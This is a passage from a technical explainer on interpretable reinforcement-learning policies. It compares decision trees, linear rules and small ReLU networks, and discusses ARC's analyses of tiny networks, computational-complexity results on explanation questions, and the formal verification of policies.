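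The last layer of the CartPole network is a linear policy with 64 inputs, but those inputs are the outputs of hidden units, and the hard part is working out what the units represent. Lipton likewise says that a model can be understood piece by piece only if its inputs are themselves understandable.

Some computed inputs make a policy easier to read. In a ball game, for example, the distance between the ball and the paddle is simpler to think about than their two separate coordinates.

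### Following one path through a tree

Here is a small tree that imitates the MountainCar policy, leaving out "no push":

- if p ≤ −0.35: push right when v > −0.021, otherwise left
- if p > −0.35: push right when v > 0.017, otherwise left

For p = −0.5 and v = 0.03, the position is below −0.35, so we use the first line. The velocity is above −0.021, so the tree pushes right. This takes two comparisons and no arithmetic.

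The path includes a condition that isn't needed to explain the action. It requires the car to be on the left and not moving left quickly, but a velocity of 0.03 is also above 0.017, so the tree would push right wherever the car was. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, show that a path can contain any number of such unnecessary conditions. In their example, a tree for tic-tac-toe classifies a case with five yes-or-no inputs, and two of them are enough to determine the answer. They argue that people can't reliably find the shortest reason by inspection and should have a program compute it.

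### Depth, leaves and order

A tree's depth and its number of leaves can grow at very different rates. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests but needs only six per decision. A completely lopsided tree of the same size, where each test either gives an action or passes the case on, can need all 63.

This is why Kohler and colleagues got different rankings from their two measures. Trees came out as more readable than networks when judged by running time, but networks could come out ahead of trees with a similar number of parameters when judged by the size of the written-out program.

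The lopsided tree is a rule list, in which the order of the rules matters. At p = −0.5, the linear MountainCar policy is equivalent to this list:

1. if v > 0.067, don't push
2. otherwise, if v > −0.0088, push right
3. otherwise, push left

Someone who read only the second rule would expect a push to the right at v = 0.068, but the first rule already covers that case. If we swapped the first two rules, the policy would never coast. To understand the twentieth rule in a longer list, a reader has to remember that all 19 earlier conditions have failed.

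Unordered rules avoid this problem, since each one means the same wherever it appears. But Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out that two such rules may give different answers for the same case, or that no rule may apply. They know of no rigorous method that guarantees a set of rules free of both faults, so anyone reading an unordered set has to check for conflicting rules and for cases that no rule covers.

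### Diagonal boundaries

At p = −0.5 and v = −0.01, the linear policy pushes left, but the small tree pushes right because v is above the tree's threshold of −0.021 at that position. The tree replaces the linear policy's sloping border with two flat steps, and at the ends of each step its threshold differs from the linear policy's by about 0.019, more than a quarter of the car's top speed.

More steps bring the tree closer to the line. Suppose every threshold must be within 0.001 of the line, which is how much one push changes the car's velocity. Each step can then cover a rise of 0.002, and the line rises by 0.075 between the left-hand wall and the flag, so the tree needs 38 steps. Each step has a leaf for left and a leaf for right, which makes 76 leaves and 75 tests. A balanced version still takes at most seven comparisons per decision, but someone reading the 75 tests would not easily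 see that they describe a straight line.

The staircase grows much faster with more inputs. In CartPole, the best velocity threshold may depend on three other inputs. If each of those needs ten steps, the tree needs 2,000 leaves, two for each of the 1,000 combinations.

An oblique tree can represent the MountainCar border exactly with the single test −1.732p + 39.067v > 0.521. However, a four-leaf oblique tree for CartPole may need eight multiplications per decision, as many as the linear policy needs to compute its two scores. Every test is also a small linear model, so units, correlated inputs and suppressor variables can mislead the reader at each one.

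Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the decisions of a network trained to play the video game Pong and found that many of the borders between decisions were diagonal. Their trees can test either one input or the difference between two, such as a player's current position minus its position a moment ago. A reader has to do only one subtraction and can usually put the result into words, in this case how far the player has moved. On the Atari games they tried, trees with only single-input tests never came close to the networks' returns, even with many tests. Trees that could also test differences matched the networks on most of the games.

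Approximating a diagonal border with a staircase matters less when the border's exact position has little effect on the return. For example, the four-leaf CartPole trees described earlier did nearly as well as possible without following any diagonal closely.

### When each form stays readable

A linear policy is readable when it has few inputs, each is a quantity that a person can name, and the reader knows their usual ranges and how they vary together. A policy with two obscure inputs can be harder to read than one with six familiar ones. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point to the scoring systems used in medicine and criminal justice, which are small enough for people to memorise, but caution that having few parts is only one component of readability.

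How large a tree can be depends on its use. A patient who wants to contest one dose needs a short path and can ignore hundreds of other leaves. Someone certifying the policy has to check every leaf, so the tree must also have few leaves in total. A rule list must be short enough for the reader to remember the earlier rules, unless its conditions are written so that they never overlap. "Push right if v is between −0.0088 and 0.067" is longer than the second rule above, but it holds anywhere in the list.

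Oblique trees are readable only if they have few tests and few weights in each test, and they are easiest to read when a test compares two quantities in the same unit.

The choice between linear and rule-based policies also depends on the task. Rudin and colleagues recommend trees and rule lists particularly for categorical inputs that interact in complex ways. In CartPole and MountainCar, a policy has to balance continuous physical inputs against each other, and a weighted sum often describes this more briefly than a tree or rule list.

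## Reading a small network from its weights

A ReLU network can also be read as weighted sums, because in any single state it acts as one weighted sum per action. But the weights change from one part of the state space to another, and there can be a huge number of parts, which makes the network difficult to read this way.

### Linear regions

With ReLU, the invented CartPole unit from earlier outputs 0.5x − 0.4ẋ + 2θ + θ̇ + 0.1 when that sum is above zero, and outputs zero otherwise. If we keep the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle as they are in the example state, the unit switches on when θ̇ rises above −0.17.

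For any state, we can note which units are on, delete the ones that are off and treat the rest as plain sums. A sum of sums is still a sum, so the network reduces to one linear formula per action. In CartPole we can subtract one formula from the other, as before, which leaves five numbers. These numbers apply to every state in which the same units are on, a set of states called a linear region.

If a change stays within one region, a what-if question is as easy to answer as it is for a linear policy. The what-if question from Slack and colleagues' form, where the second layer stayed off, was an easy case of this kind.

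We can work out how many regions are possible. Each unit in the first layer makes one straight cut through the space of inputs. With 64 units and four inputs, the cuts can produce at most 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664 + 635,376 = 679,121 regions, where each term is the number of ways to choose zero, one, two, three or four of the 64 cuts. A second layer of 64 units can cut each of those regions into as many pieces again, so the limit for a ReLU version of the CartPole network is about 460 billion. (The tanh version has no exact regions, because its units bend smoothly.)

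A running policy may visit very few of these regions. A 500-step episode can't reach more than 500 of them, and it probably reaches far fewer if the pole stays nearly upright. Someone who wants to explain ordinary behaviour can start with the regions the policy visits, although a hard shove could push the cart into a region with a very different formula.

### A network with ten parameters

The best evidence on how far this kind of reading can go comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit, released in January 2026. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks with sequences. They are not control policies, because a network's answer has no effect on its next input, and performance is the share of correct answers rather than a return.

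ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, meaning they take in one number at a time and their hidden units feed back into each other between numbers. The smallest one ARC analyses handles lists of two, where the second-largest number is the smaller one. It has two hidden units and ten weights: two from the input, four among the hidden units and four to the scores for "first" and "second".

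The first step is to rescale the units. If we double every weight into a ReLU unit and halve every weight out of it, the network's output doesn't change, so we can't compare weights across units until they are on a common scale. (A unit's weight to itself counts as both, so it stays the same.) ARC rescaled the network so that one unit, A, has an input weight of 1 and the other, B, has an input weight of −1.

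If the first number, x₀, is positive, A now holds x₀ and B holds zero. If x₀ is negative, B holds −x₀ and A holds zero. The second number, x₁, then changes the units as follows:

new A = ReLU(x₁ − pA + qB)

new B = ReLU(−x₁ + rA − sB)

ARC found that p and s are between 0 and 1, while q and r are at least 1. A raises the score for "first" and lowers the score for "second", and B does the opposite.

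There are four on-or-off switches here, two for each number, and so 16 conceivable patterns. Only six can occur:

| | Only A on | Both on | Only B on |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ positive | x₁ above r·x₀ | x₁ between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | x₁ below p·x₀ |
| x₀ negative | x₁ above s·x₀ | x₁ between q·x₀ and s·x₀ | x₁ below q·x₀ |
| Network's answer | first | depends on the weights | second |

When only A is on, x₁ is always the larger number, so "first" is correct. This follows for a positive x₀ because r is at least 1, and for a negative x₀ because s is at most 1. Likewise, "second" is correct whenever only B is on. The network can make mistakes only when both units are on, which happens when the two numbers are fairly close.

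In those two regions, the score for "second" minus the score for "first" equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are combinations of the weights. If a₀ and a₁ were equal, the answer would flip exactly where x₀ = x₁, as it should. In the trained network they differ by about one part in 2,048, so the slope of the border is off by about 1/2,048. Near a slope of 1, this rotates the border by half as much, or about 1/4,096 of a radian.

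The network gives wrong answers in two thin wedges between its own border and the correct one, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. Together, the wedges span 1/2,048 of a radian. ARC draws both numbers independently from a normal distribution, which makes every direction from the origin equally likely. A full circle is 2π radians, so the error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

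The analysis also shows how to improve the network. If p, q, r and s are all 1, A becomes ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and B becomes ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The two units are then never on at the same time, and with equal output weights the network is always right.

### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network ARC describes has four hidden units, takes lists of three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. With 32 parameters, it is the largest network that ARC thinks it more or less understands. Three numbers and four units give 12 switches, and checking every region separately would have made the explanation too long. ARC found approximate symmetries among the regions, so one calculation could cover several of them. ARC also used what it had learned to build a version by hand that is 99.99% accurate.

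The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, takes lists of ten, and is 95.3% accurate. Its 160 switches give about 10⁴⁸ conceivable patterns. Most can never occur, but there are still far too many to check one by one, so ARC looked for groups of units that depend only on each other.

Units 2 and 4 form such a group. In rounded form, their weights amount to this:

new unit 2 = ReLU(unit 2 + unit 4)

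new unit 4 = ReLU(x − unit 2 − unit 4)

Suppose the list starts with 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. Units 2 and 4 hold 0 and 0.4 after the first number, 0.4 and 0.5 after the second, and 0.9 and 0 after the third. Their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if every number is negative. Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it.

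Units 6 and 7 depend on these two. Unit 7 measures how far the latest number is below the largest so far, which in the example is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Unit 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest. Without the 0.9, the largest number is 0.4, so unit 6 holds 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. Unit 1 leaves out the number two places before the latest.

These "leave-one-out" values are useful because the second-largest number in a list is the maximum once the largest is removed. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten values with 99% accuracy, but it needs 22 hidden units. The trained network has only 16, so it must use a different method for at least part of the task.

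That leaves 11 units, most of which have strong connections to many others. ARC could not match most of the trained units with units in the hand-built network. The formulas for the five decoded units are also approximate, because they round weights close to 0 or 1 to exactly 0 or 1. ARC did not calculate the total effect of these small errors, which matter more for units that depend on several others.

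### Accuracy deduced from the weights

ARC has an unusually strict standard for explaining a network. The explanation must yield an estimate of the network's accuracy by deduction from the weights, without running the network on examples.

One test of an estimate deduced from a network's weights is whether it is as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. Sampling is hard to beat because running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 random lists and counting the correct answers takes a computer only moments, and the typical error is about 0.2 percentage points. Deduction easily beat sampling for the ten-parameter network, which errs so rarely that sampling would need tens of thousands of lists to measure its error rate. For the 32-parameter network, the two methods did about equally well. ARC would consider matching sampling on the 432-parameter network "a major research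 breakthrough".

The other test, surprise accounting, measures, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. For the ten-parameter network, ARC counted one bit for each of 18 yes-or-no checks on the signs and sizes of numbers, plus 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in two regions. The 40-bit total is plausibly no more than training had to get right, so ARC counts this as full understanding. A list of every region in a deep network would fail the test because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and the list would soon contain more information than the weights.

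This is a much stricter standard than simulatability. A person could work out one answer from the 432-parameter network by hand in about seven hours, at ten seconds per multiplication, and still not know why 95.3% of its answers are right. Even the linear CartPole rule, whose four weights are easy to use, would not meet it alone. We would have to combine the weights with the equations of motion to deduce that the rule keeps the pole up for 500 steps. An engineer who only wants to know why the cart went left does not need such a deduction.

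Reading a network's weights becomes useful when failures are rare. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure even when no sample has contained one. One of Kundu's repaired MountainCar networks ran out of time in one of 1,024 test episodes. If it had failed once in ten million episodes, the same test would probably have missed the fault.

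ARC challenged readers to find a method that matches sampling on the 432-parameter network. In the comments on *AlgZoo*, one reader fitted units 1, 6, 7 and 8 with a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the units' values, though only about 95% in some subsets. The reader had not yet looked at large parts of the network.

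Another reader, Martin Keane, found that the network was 100% accurate when every number except the largest two was set to zero, so its usual mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Disabling almost any unit hurt accuracy badly, so the undecoded units also contribute to the network's accuracy. Keane also found that the pattern of switches was quite stable after a large number arrived. This made it possible to merge the later steps into a single linear formula for each pair of positions of the two largest numbers. There are only 90 such pairs, compared with 10⁴⁸ conceivable patterns of switches.

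The Alignment Research Center (ARC) responded by asking for an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane then posted the merged formulas but was unsure whether they met this request. As of early December 2026, neither researchers nor AI systems appear to have published a solution. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from mid-2026, still describes the problem as challenging for trained networks, "even for tiny models".

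ARC is now working on networks with random weights as a first step. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that formulas can beat sampling on wide networks of this kind, but that the formulas break down as the number of layers grows. The first phase of ARC's contest used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. The contestant jamesrahenry reports in *Predicting a network without running* that sampling did better than pure formulas on these networks, and that AI agents ran most of the experiments. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used wider and shallower networks, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

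In tests by jamesrahenry, formulas kept their advantage up to about 24 layers when each layer had 64 units. They would therefore probably also have an advantage on a random network with two layers of 64 units, the size of the CartPole network. Trained networks are harder because training gives the weights a structure that formulas for random networks don't account for.

### A larger network with readable plans

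Some much larger networks are easier to read, at least in part. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a policy network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get stuck for good by pushing one into a corner. The network has about 1.3 million parameters, nearly 300 times as many as the CartPole network.

The network's three recurrent layers have 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for every square of the puzzle, and the network applies the same weights at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and could label 75 of them. Many represent a plan. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel means that the network is going to push a box right from that square. Some channels cover the next few moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push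 two boxes through the same square in different directions.

The weights show how a plan forms. Some weights start short paths at the boxes and the targets. Others extend each path one square at a time, going straight if possible and turning otherwise, until it reaches a wall or a target. If two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other and only the stronger stays active. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a puzzle with two equally good routes. When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

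They also changed the values in the channels to test whether they could make the network take a different move that they chose. Over 10,000 moves, this worked 98.9% of the time with the channels that hold the next action, 86.3% with the box-movement channels, and 53.2% with the channels for the player's own path. The last rate is lower partly because those channels have no effect while the player is pushing a box.

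In another test, the researchers erased the information a group of channels carried over from earlier steps. Erasing it from the 59 channels that represent paths reduced the share of solved puzzles by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. To compare groups of equal size, the researchers also erased it from 37 path channels chosen at random, which still reduced the share by 41.3%.

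The explanation is incomplete. The 21 unlabelled channels sometimes matter, apparently more on difficult puzzles. Paths also tend to grow towards boxes and targets that are within about 10 to 15 squares, and the researchers don't know why.

This network is more readable than one with 432 parameters partly because Taufeeque and colleagues set themselves an easier task. They did not try to deduce the share of puzzles the network solves, and by ARC's standard their account would fail too. The puzzle also helps, because its squares and directions already have names and the network uses the same weights at every square, so one explanation covers the whole board. CartPole has no such repetition, and a policy with four inputs and 64 units per layer may combine position, speed and angle differently in every unit.

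Size alone may not make units harder to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most units in very large networks have an understandable role, and that flaws in the designs they studied misled earlier researchers. But labeling every unit would not be enough to predict how the units work together.

### Training a network to be readable

An engineer who controls the training can make the weights easier to read. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained policies with two hidden layers of 32 units to move around small grids. They gave each unit a position on an imaginary map and penalized every connection, with longer connections penalized more. From time to time, they swapped the positions of units if this lowered the total penalty.

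The penalty grows with the logarithm of one plus a weight's size, so it is lower for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same total size. If we ignore distance, the penalty is log 3, or about 1.10, for a single weight of 2, and 2 log 2, or about 1.39, for two weights of 1. A penalty proportional to size would be the same in both cases.

The units gradually separated into modules, each handling movement along one axis. Soligo and colleagues checked this by setting all the weights in one module to −50, which effectively switches it off. This cut up-and-down moves by 95% in one network and forward-and-backward moves by 83% in another. The separation was less clean in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other cut them by only 42%.

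When the modules emerged, the networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty. Their return was 0.8% lower in a task where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys, and 11.4% and 12.5% lower in two tasks with moving obstacles. Training also took 17% longer on average.

The method exposed a fault in a policy for Pong. The network was too simple to split into modules, but it had so few connections left that it was easy to see the policy relied heavily on the opponent's position. Relying on it worked only because the opponent always follows the ball. Soligo and colleagues trained new policies without the opponent's position as an input, and these did only slightly worse.

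How interpretable a small network is also depends on its architecture. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, compared compact networks with similar numbers of units. For each unit, they trained a decision tree to predict the unit's output from the state. Each path through the tree describes one kind of situation, such as "the pendulum is hanging to the right and swinging clockwise". A unit is easier to describe if its tree has few, short paths. Ideally, each situation is also closely tied to a single unit, which Wang and colleagues measured with a score called the mutual information gap.

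The best results came from neural circuit policies, a sparsely connected recurrent design inspired by a worm's nervous system:

| | Ordinary fully connected network | Neural circuit policy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated running robot: paths per unit | 5.66 | 3.94 |
| Simulated running robot: tests per path | 2.54 | 2.08 |
| Simulated running robot: mutual information gap (higher is better) | 0.18 | 0.22 |
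| Driving from camera images: paths per unit | 4.88 | 4.12 |
| Driving from camera images: tests per path | 2.36 | 2.00 |
| Driving from camera images: mutual information gap | 0.14 | 0.39 |

In the running robot, one unit followed the phases of the gait, and another was most active when the robot was about to trip. An engineer could monitor the second unit as a warning signal.

Wang and colleagues did not test whether people understand these networks better. They relied on Lage and colleagues' study, in which longer rule sets slowed people down only slightly. A tree may also be short because it describes its unit badly, so we need to know its prediction error as well as its size.

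### A procedure for a policy with thousands of parameters

For a trained ReLU policy the size of the CartPole network, a sensible order of work is as follows.

1. Run the policy for several hundred episodes, including some with unusual starting states and sudden pushes. Record every state and which units were on.
2. Simplify the network. Units that were never on can go, and units that were always on are just weighted sums, which we can merge into the next layer. Then set the smallest weights to zero (Soligo and colleagues used a cutoff of 1% of the largest weight in the layer) and check that the actions and the return stay the same.
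3. Count the patterns of units that were on. If a few dozen cover nearly all the states, work out the linear formula for each and read it like any other linear policy, with the same care about units of measurement and correlated inputs. Turning the regions into if-then rules is a further step.
4. If there are too many patterns, rescale the units and look for groups that depend mainly on each other. Propose a formula for each unit from its weights before checking it against the recorded values.
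5. Predict how the actions will change if a unit or group is disabled, and only then disable it. Replacing its output with its average is a gentler test than setting its weights to −50, which can push the rest of the network into states it never normally reaches.
6. Write a new policy using only the explanation, and run it. Compare its return with the network's, and compare the two policies' actions on the states that the new one reaches.

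A tanh network needs a different third step because it has no regions where it is exactly linear. Units whose sums stay close to zero are almost linear, and units whose outputs stay close to −1 or 1 are almost constant. The units in between need closer analysis.

One sign that the reading is failing is that the number of patterns keeps rising as we record more episodes. Each region of a CartPole policy needs five numbers, so with more than 922 regions the list of formulas is longer than the network's 4,610 parameters, even without describing the borders between regions.

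Another bad sign is that most units connect strongly to most others, as in the undecoded part of ARC's 432-parameter network. It is also a bad sign if disabling a unit with no known role changes many actions, or if a formula fits well on average but badly in one group of states, which may be the states where the pole is about to fall.

The sixth step is the hardest to pass by luck. Even if each formula explains 99% of its unit's variation, the resulting policy can still let the pole fall, because small errors in the first layer affect every unit in the second, and each wrong push changes the states that follow.

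## Questions a computer can answer exactly

Nobody can take in 4,610 parameters at once, but a computer can use them to answer precise questions about a network, such as which change to the inputs would alter an action. It can answer the same questions about a tree or a weighted sum, but the amount of computation can differ enormously between kinds of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) calls one kind of model more interpretable than another if such questions are computationally easier to answer for it. The paper doesn't claim this is the right definition, since most definitions of interpretability depend on people.

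### Three questions about one rule

The models in their study have inputs that are either on (1) or off (0), and they give a yes-or-no answer. Take a linear policy that acts if

3a + 2b − 4c ≥ 2

and suppose that a and b are on and c is off. The sum is 5, so the policy acts.

A patient contesting a dose might want to know the fewest inputs that would have to be switched to change the decision. Here, switching c on lowers the sum by 4, switching a off lowers it by 3, and switching b off lowers it by 2. The sum has to fall by more than 3, so switching c is enough, since it brings the sum down to 1. For a longer rule, we would sort the inputs by how much each switch lowers the sum, then switch them in that order, largest first, until the decision changed. This always finds the fewest switches, because each switch changes the sum by the same amount whatever the other inputs are.

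We can also look for the smallest set of inputs that fixes the decision, whatever values the others take. The same sorted list works here. If we hold only c at its current value, the sum can still drop to 0. If we hold c and a, the lowest possible sum is 3, so the policy acts regardless of b. The answer is therefore two inputs. (Holding c and b also works, with a lowest sum of exactly 2.)

The last question is about counting. If we know only that c is off, a and b have four possible combinations, and the policy acts in three of them.

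This tree makes the same decisions:

- if c is on: don't act
- if c is off and a is on: act
- if c and a are off: act when b is on, otherwise don't

To find the smallest change, we count the switches needed to reach each leaf with the opposite action. Reaching the "c is on" leaf takes one switch and reaching the "all off" leaf takes two, so the smallest change is again one. Counting cases is just as simple, because no input can reach two leaves and we can add the cases each leaf covers. With c off, the second line covers two of the four cases and "b is on" covers one, for a total of three.

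### Where trees and linear models swap places

Barceló and colleagues worked out how the difficulty grows with model size. They used free binary decision diagrams, a more general form of decision tree in which branches can merge and no path tests the same input twice. Their linear models have a single layer and a threshold, like the rule above, and their networks use ReLU.

| Question about one decision | Decision diagrams, including trees | Linear threshold models | ReLU networks |
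|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that alters it | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that fixes it | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set of inputs fixes it | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions that keep it | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, because a fast method for one would give a fast method for all problems in NP. coNP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could get the answers to other NP problems instantly. #P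 contains problems of counting solutions, which researchers believe are harder still.

No question is easier to answer for a network than for a tree or a linear model, but neither of those two is easier for every question. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the decision is harder for trees, because an input can matter in one branch and not in another, so no single ranking of the inputs works. Suppose a tree acts if a is on, or if b and c are both on, and all three are on now. If we drop a first, we have to keep both b and c. If we drop b first, we can also drop c and keep only a.

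Marques-Silva and Ignatiev advise having a program find the reasons behind a tree's decisions. A program can quickly find a reason with nothing superfluous in it, but finding the shortest one may take far longer in a large tree.

Counting is harder for linear models than for decision trees because linear models have no leaves that sort the cases into groups, and the number of possible sums can double with each input. The difficulty depends on the weights. If they are small whole numbers, many combinations of inputs have the same sum, so a program can keep a running count for each sum instead of each combination. Barceló and colleagues also show that a computer can efficiently approximate the count for any linear model but, under standard assumptions, not for networks in general.

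The table measures work relative to the size of the model, which can make trees look easier to analyze than they are. The rule "act if at least 11 of 21 inputs are on" needs only 21 equal weights and a threshold, but the equivalent tree has 705,432 leaves, so analyzing it can take a lot of work even if a program processes each leaf quickly. A decision diagram needs only 121 tests for this rule, because it can merge branches that have the same number of inputs on and the same number off so far.

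### Why hidden units defeat the sorting trick

Here is a network with four on-or-off inputs and two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(c + d)

The network acts if its score, 3h₁ + h₂, is at least 3. With every input off, both units output zero and the network doesn't act. Switching on c or d alone raises the score by 1, while switching on a or b alone doesn't change it, so c and d come first in the sorted list. But switching on both c and d raises the score only to 2. The smallest change that makes the network act is switching on both a and b, which raises the score to 3. Sorting doesn't find this pair because the effect of a depends on b.

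We could find the pair by trying all six. But there are about 848 million ways to choose ten inputs from 40, and no known method avoids this kind of search for every network.

The unit h₁ is on only when a and b are both on, so it computes a logical "and". Other units can compute "or" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Hard problems about formulas therefore become hard problems about networks. To show that finding the smallest change is hard, Barceló and colleagues start from a different classic problem, finding the fewest points in a diagram that together touch all of its lines.

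Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty, since all the hardness results in the table hold for networks with a small, fixed number of layers. Barceló and colleagues find that depth matters on a finer scale, but the gap they prove is between networks with, for example, 6 and 36 layers, and it depends on an unproven assumption. Their result doesn't help in choosing between one hidden layer and two.

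### What hardness means for one small network

An NP-complete question is hard in the worst case as models grow, but this tells us little about one particular network. If a network has 20 on-or-off inputs and two layers of 64 units, a computer can try all 1,048,576 input combinations in seconds, using about six billion multiplications. With 60 inputs, trying every combination would take far too long, but a solver that rules out many combinations at once might still succeed.

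No one has proved that NP-complete questions take exponential time, either. Many researchers used to assume something close to this, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, about the NP-complete problem 3-SAT (finding values that make a certain kind of logical formula true). In October 2026 OpenAI proved the hypothesis false, as complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't give faster methods for all NP problems, and it has no practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

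The P versus NP question, still open in early December 2026, is whether NP-complete problems can be solved in polynomial time. Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if they can't, solvers may work well on the problems people care about. "NP-complete" in the table therefore means "as hard as anything in NP" and does not indicate how long a solver will need for a given policy.

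### Inputs that never matter

An engineer may want to know which inputs a policy ever uses, not just which ones determined a single decision. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, studied this question for the same three kinds of model by looking for the smallest set of inputs that determines the decision in every state.

For decision trees, finding the smallest set of inputs that determines one decision is NP-complete, but finding the smallest set that determines every decision takes polynomial time. A program can check a set by comparing the leaves in pairs. If two leaves have different actions but their paths agree on the chosen inputs, the set is too small.

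For linear models it is the other way round, and the wider question is coNP-complete. For example, the rule 3a + 2b − 4c ≥ 2 could have a fourth input, d, with a weight of 0.5. The first three inputs can produce eight sums: −4, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The highest sum below the threshold is 1, and adding 0.5 to it doesn't reach 2, so d never changes a decision even though its weight isn't zero. If d had a weight of 1, it would matter only when a, b and c are all on. With dozens of inputs and awkward weights, a program may have to search a huge number of sums to find such a case.

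For networks the wider question is also coNP-complete. This is easier than the Σ₂ᵖ-complete question about one decision because there is only one smallest set of inputs for all decisions. A program can find that set by trying to drop each input in turn, in any order, which takes one solver query per input, or four for CartPole. A single decision can have exponentially many sets from which nothing can be dropped, and the program may have to search through them.

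Bassan and colleagues therefore find that hidden layers make several questions about single decisions harder, but not the corresponding questions about all decisions.

All these definitions allow every combination of inputs, including ones that never occur. If a CartPole policy gives positive weights to two angle sensors that always agree, the smallest set includes both, although either would be enough in practice.

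### Searching for a counterexample

Verifying a policy means proving that it has a certain property. An engineer describes a state in which the property fails, and a program called a solver searches for one. The solver either returns such a state, called a counterexample, or proves that none exists. A proof covers every state in the range the engineer chose, whereas a test covers only the states that occurred during the test.

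Suppose we want to check that the linear CartPole rule pushes right whenever the pole leans right by at least 0.1 and is not swinging back, with x and ẋ between −0.5 and 0.5. The rule pushes right if 1.0x + 1.7ẋ + 19θ + 3.5θ̇ is above zero. The lowest sum these conditions allow is −0.5 − 0.85 + 1.9 + 0 = 0.55, which is above zero, so one line of arithmetic proves the property.

If x and ẋ can go down to −1, the lowest sum is −1 − 1.7 + 1.9 + 0 = −0.8, and the rule pushes left. This is a counterexample, but the property may be wrong rather than the rule. The cart is left of centre and moving away, and as we saw earlier, this rule brings a cart back by first pushing it further out. The solver only checks whether the rule satisfies the property, not whether the property is right.

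For a tree, the solver checks whether any leaf that pushes left can be reached under the same conditions. For a ReLU network, it can start by computing the range of each hidden unit's sum. The invented CartPole unit from earlier has the sum 0.5x − 0.4ẋ + 2θ + θ̇ + 0.1. If x and ẋ are between −0.2 and 0.2, the sum is at least −0.1 − 0.08 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.12, so the unit is always on and the solver can treat it as a weighted sum. If x and ẋ are between −0.5 and 0.5, the sum can fall to −0.15, so the solver may have to consider the unit both on and off. With 128 uncertain units there could be 2¹²⁸ cases, but narrow input ranges often leave only a few units uncertain.

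Solvers have become much faster at this. A standard test uses 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, 300 ReLU units in six layers, and about 13,300 parameters, nearly three times as many as the CartPole network. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2023 contest allowed 116 seconds for each check. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tool finished many of the checks in one to three seconds, although some of its competitors returned no answer.

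These checks concern one decision at a time. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) warns that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still become unsafe, because small errors add up over a long episode. To rule this out, the solver also needs the equations of motion, so that it can compute how the state changes from one step to the next. Tools for doing this with neural network controllers include Verisig and POLAR, both cited in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026).

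### What Bastani and colleagues proved about trees

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to copy networks and then verified the trees. They started with robustness, which is how far all the inputs can shift before the action might change. This is the smallest-change question for continuous inputs.

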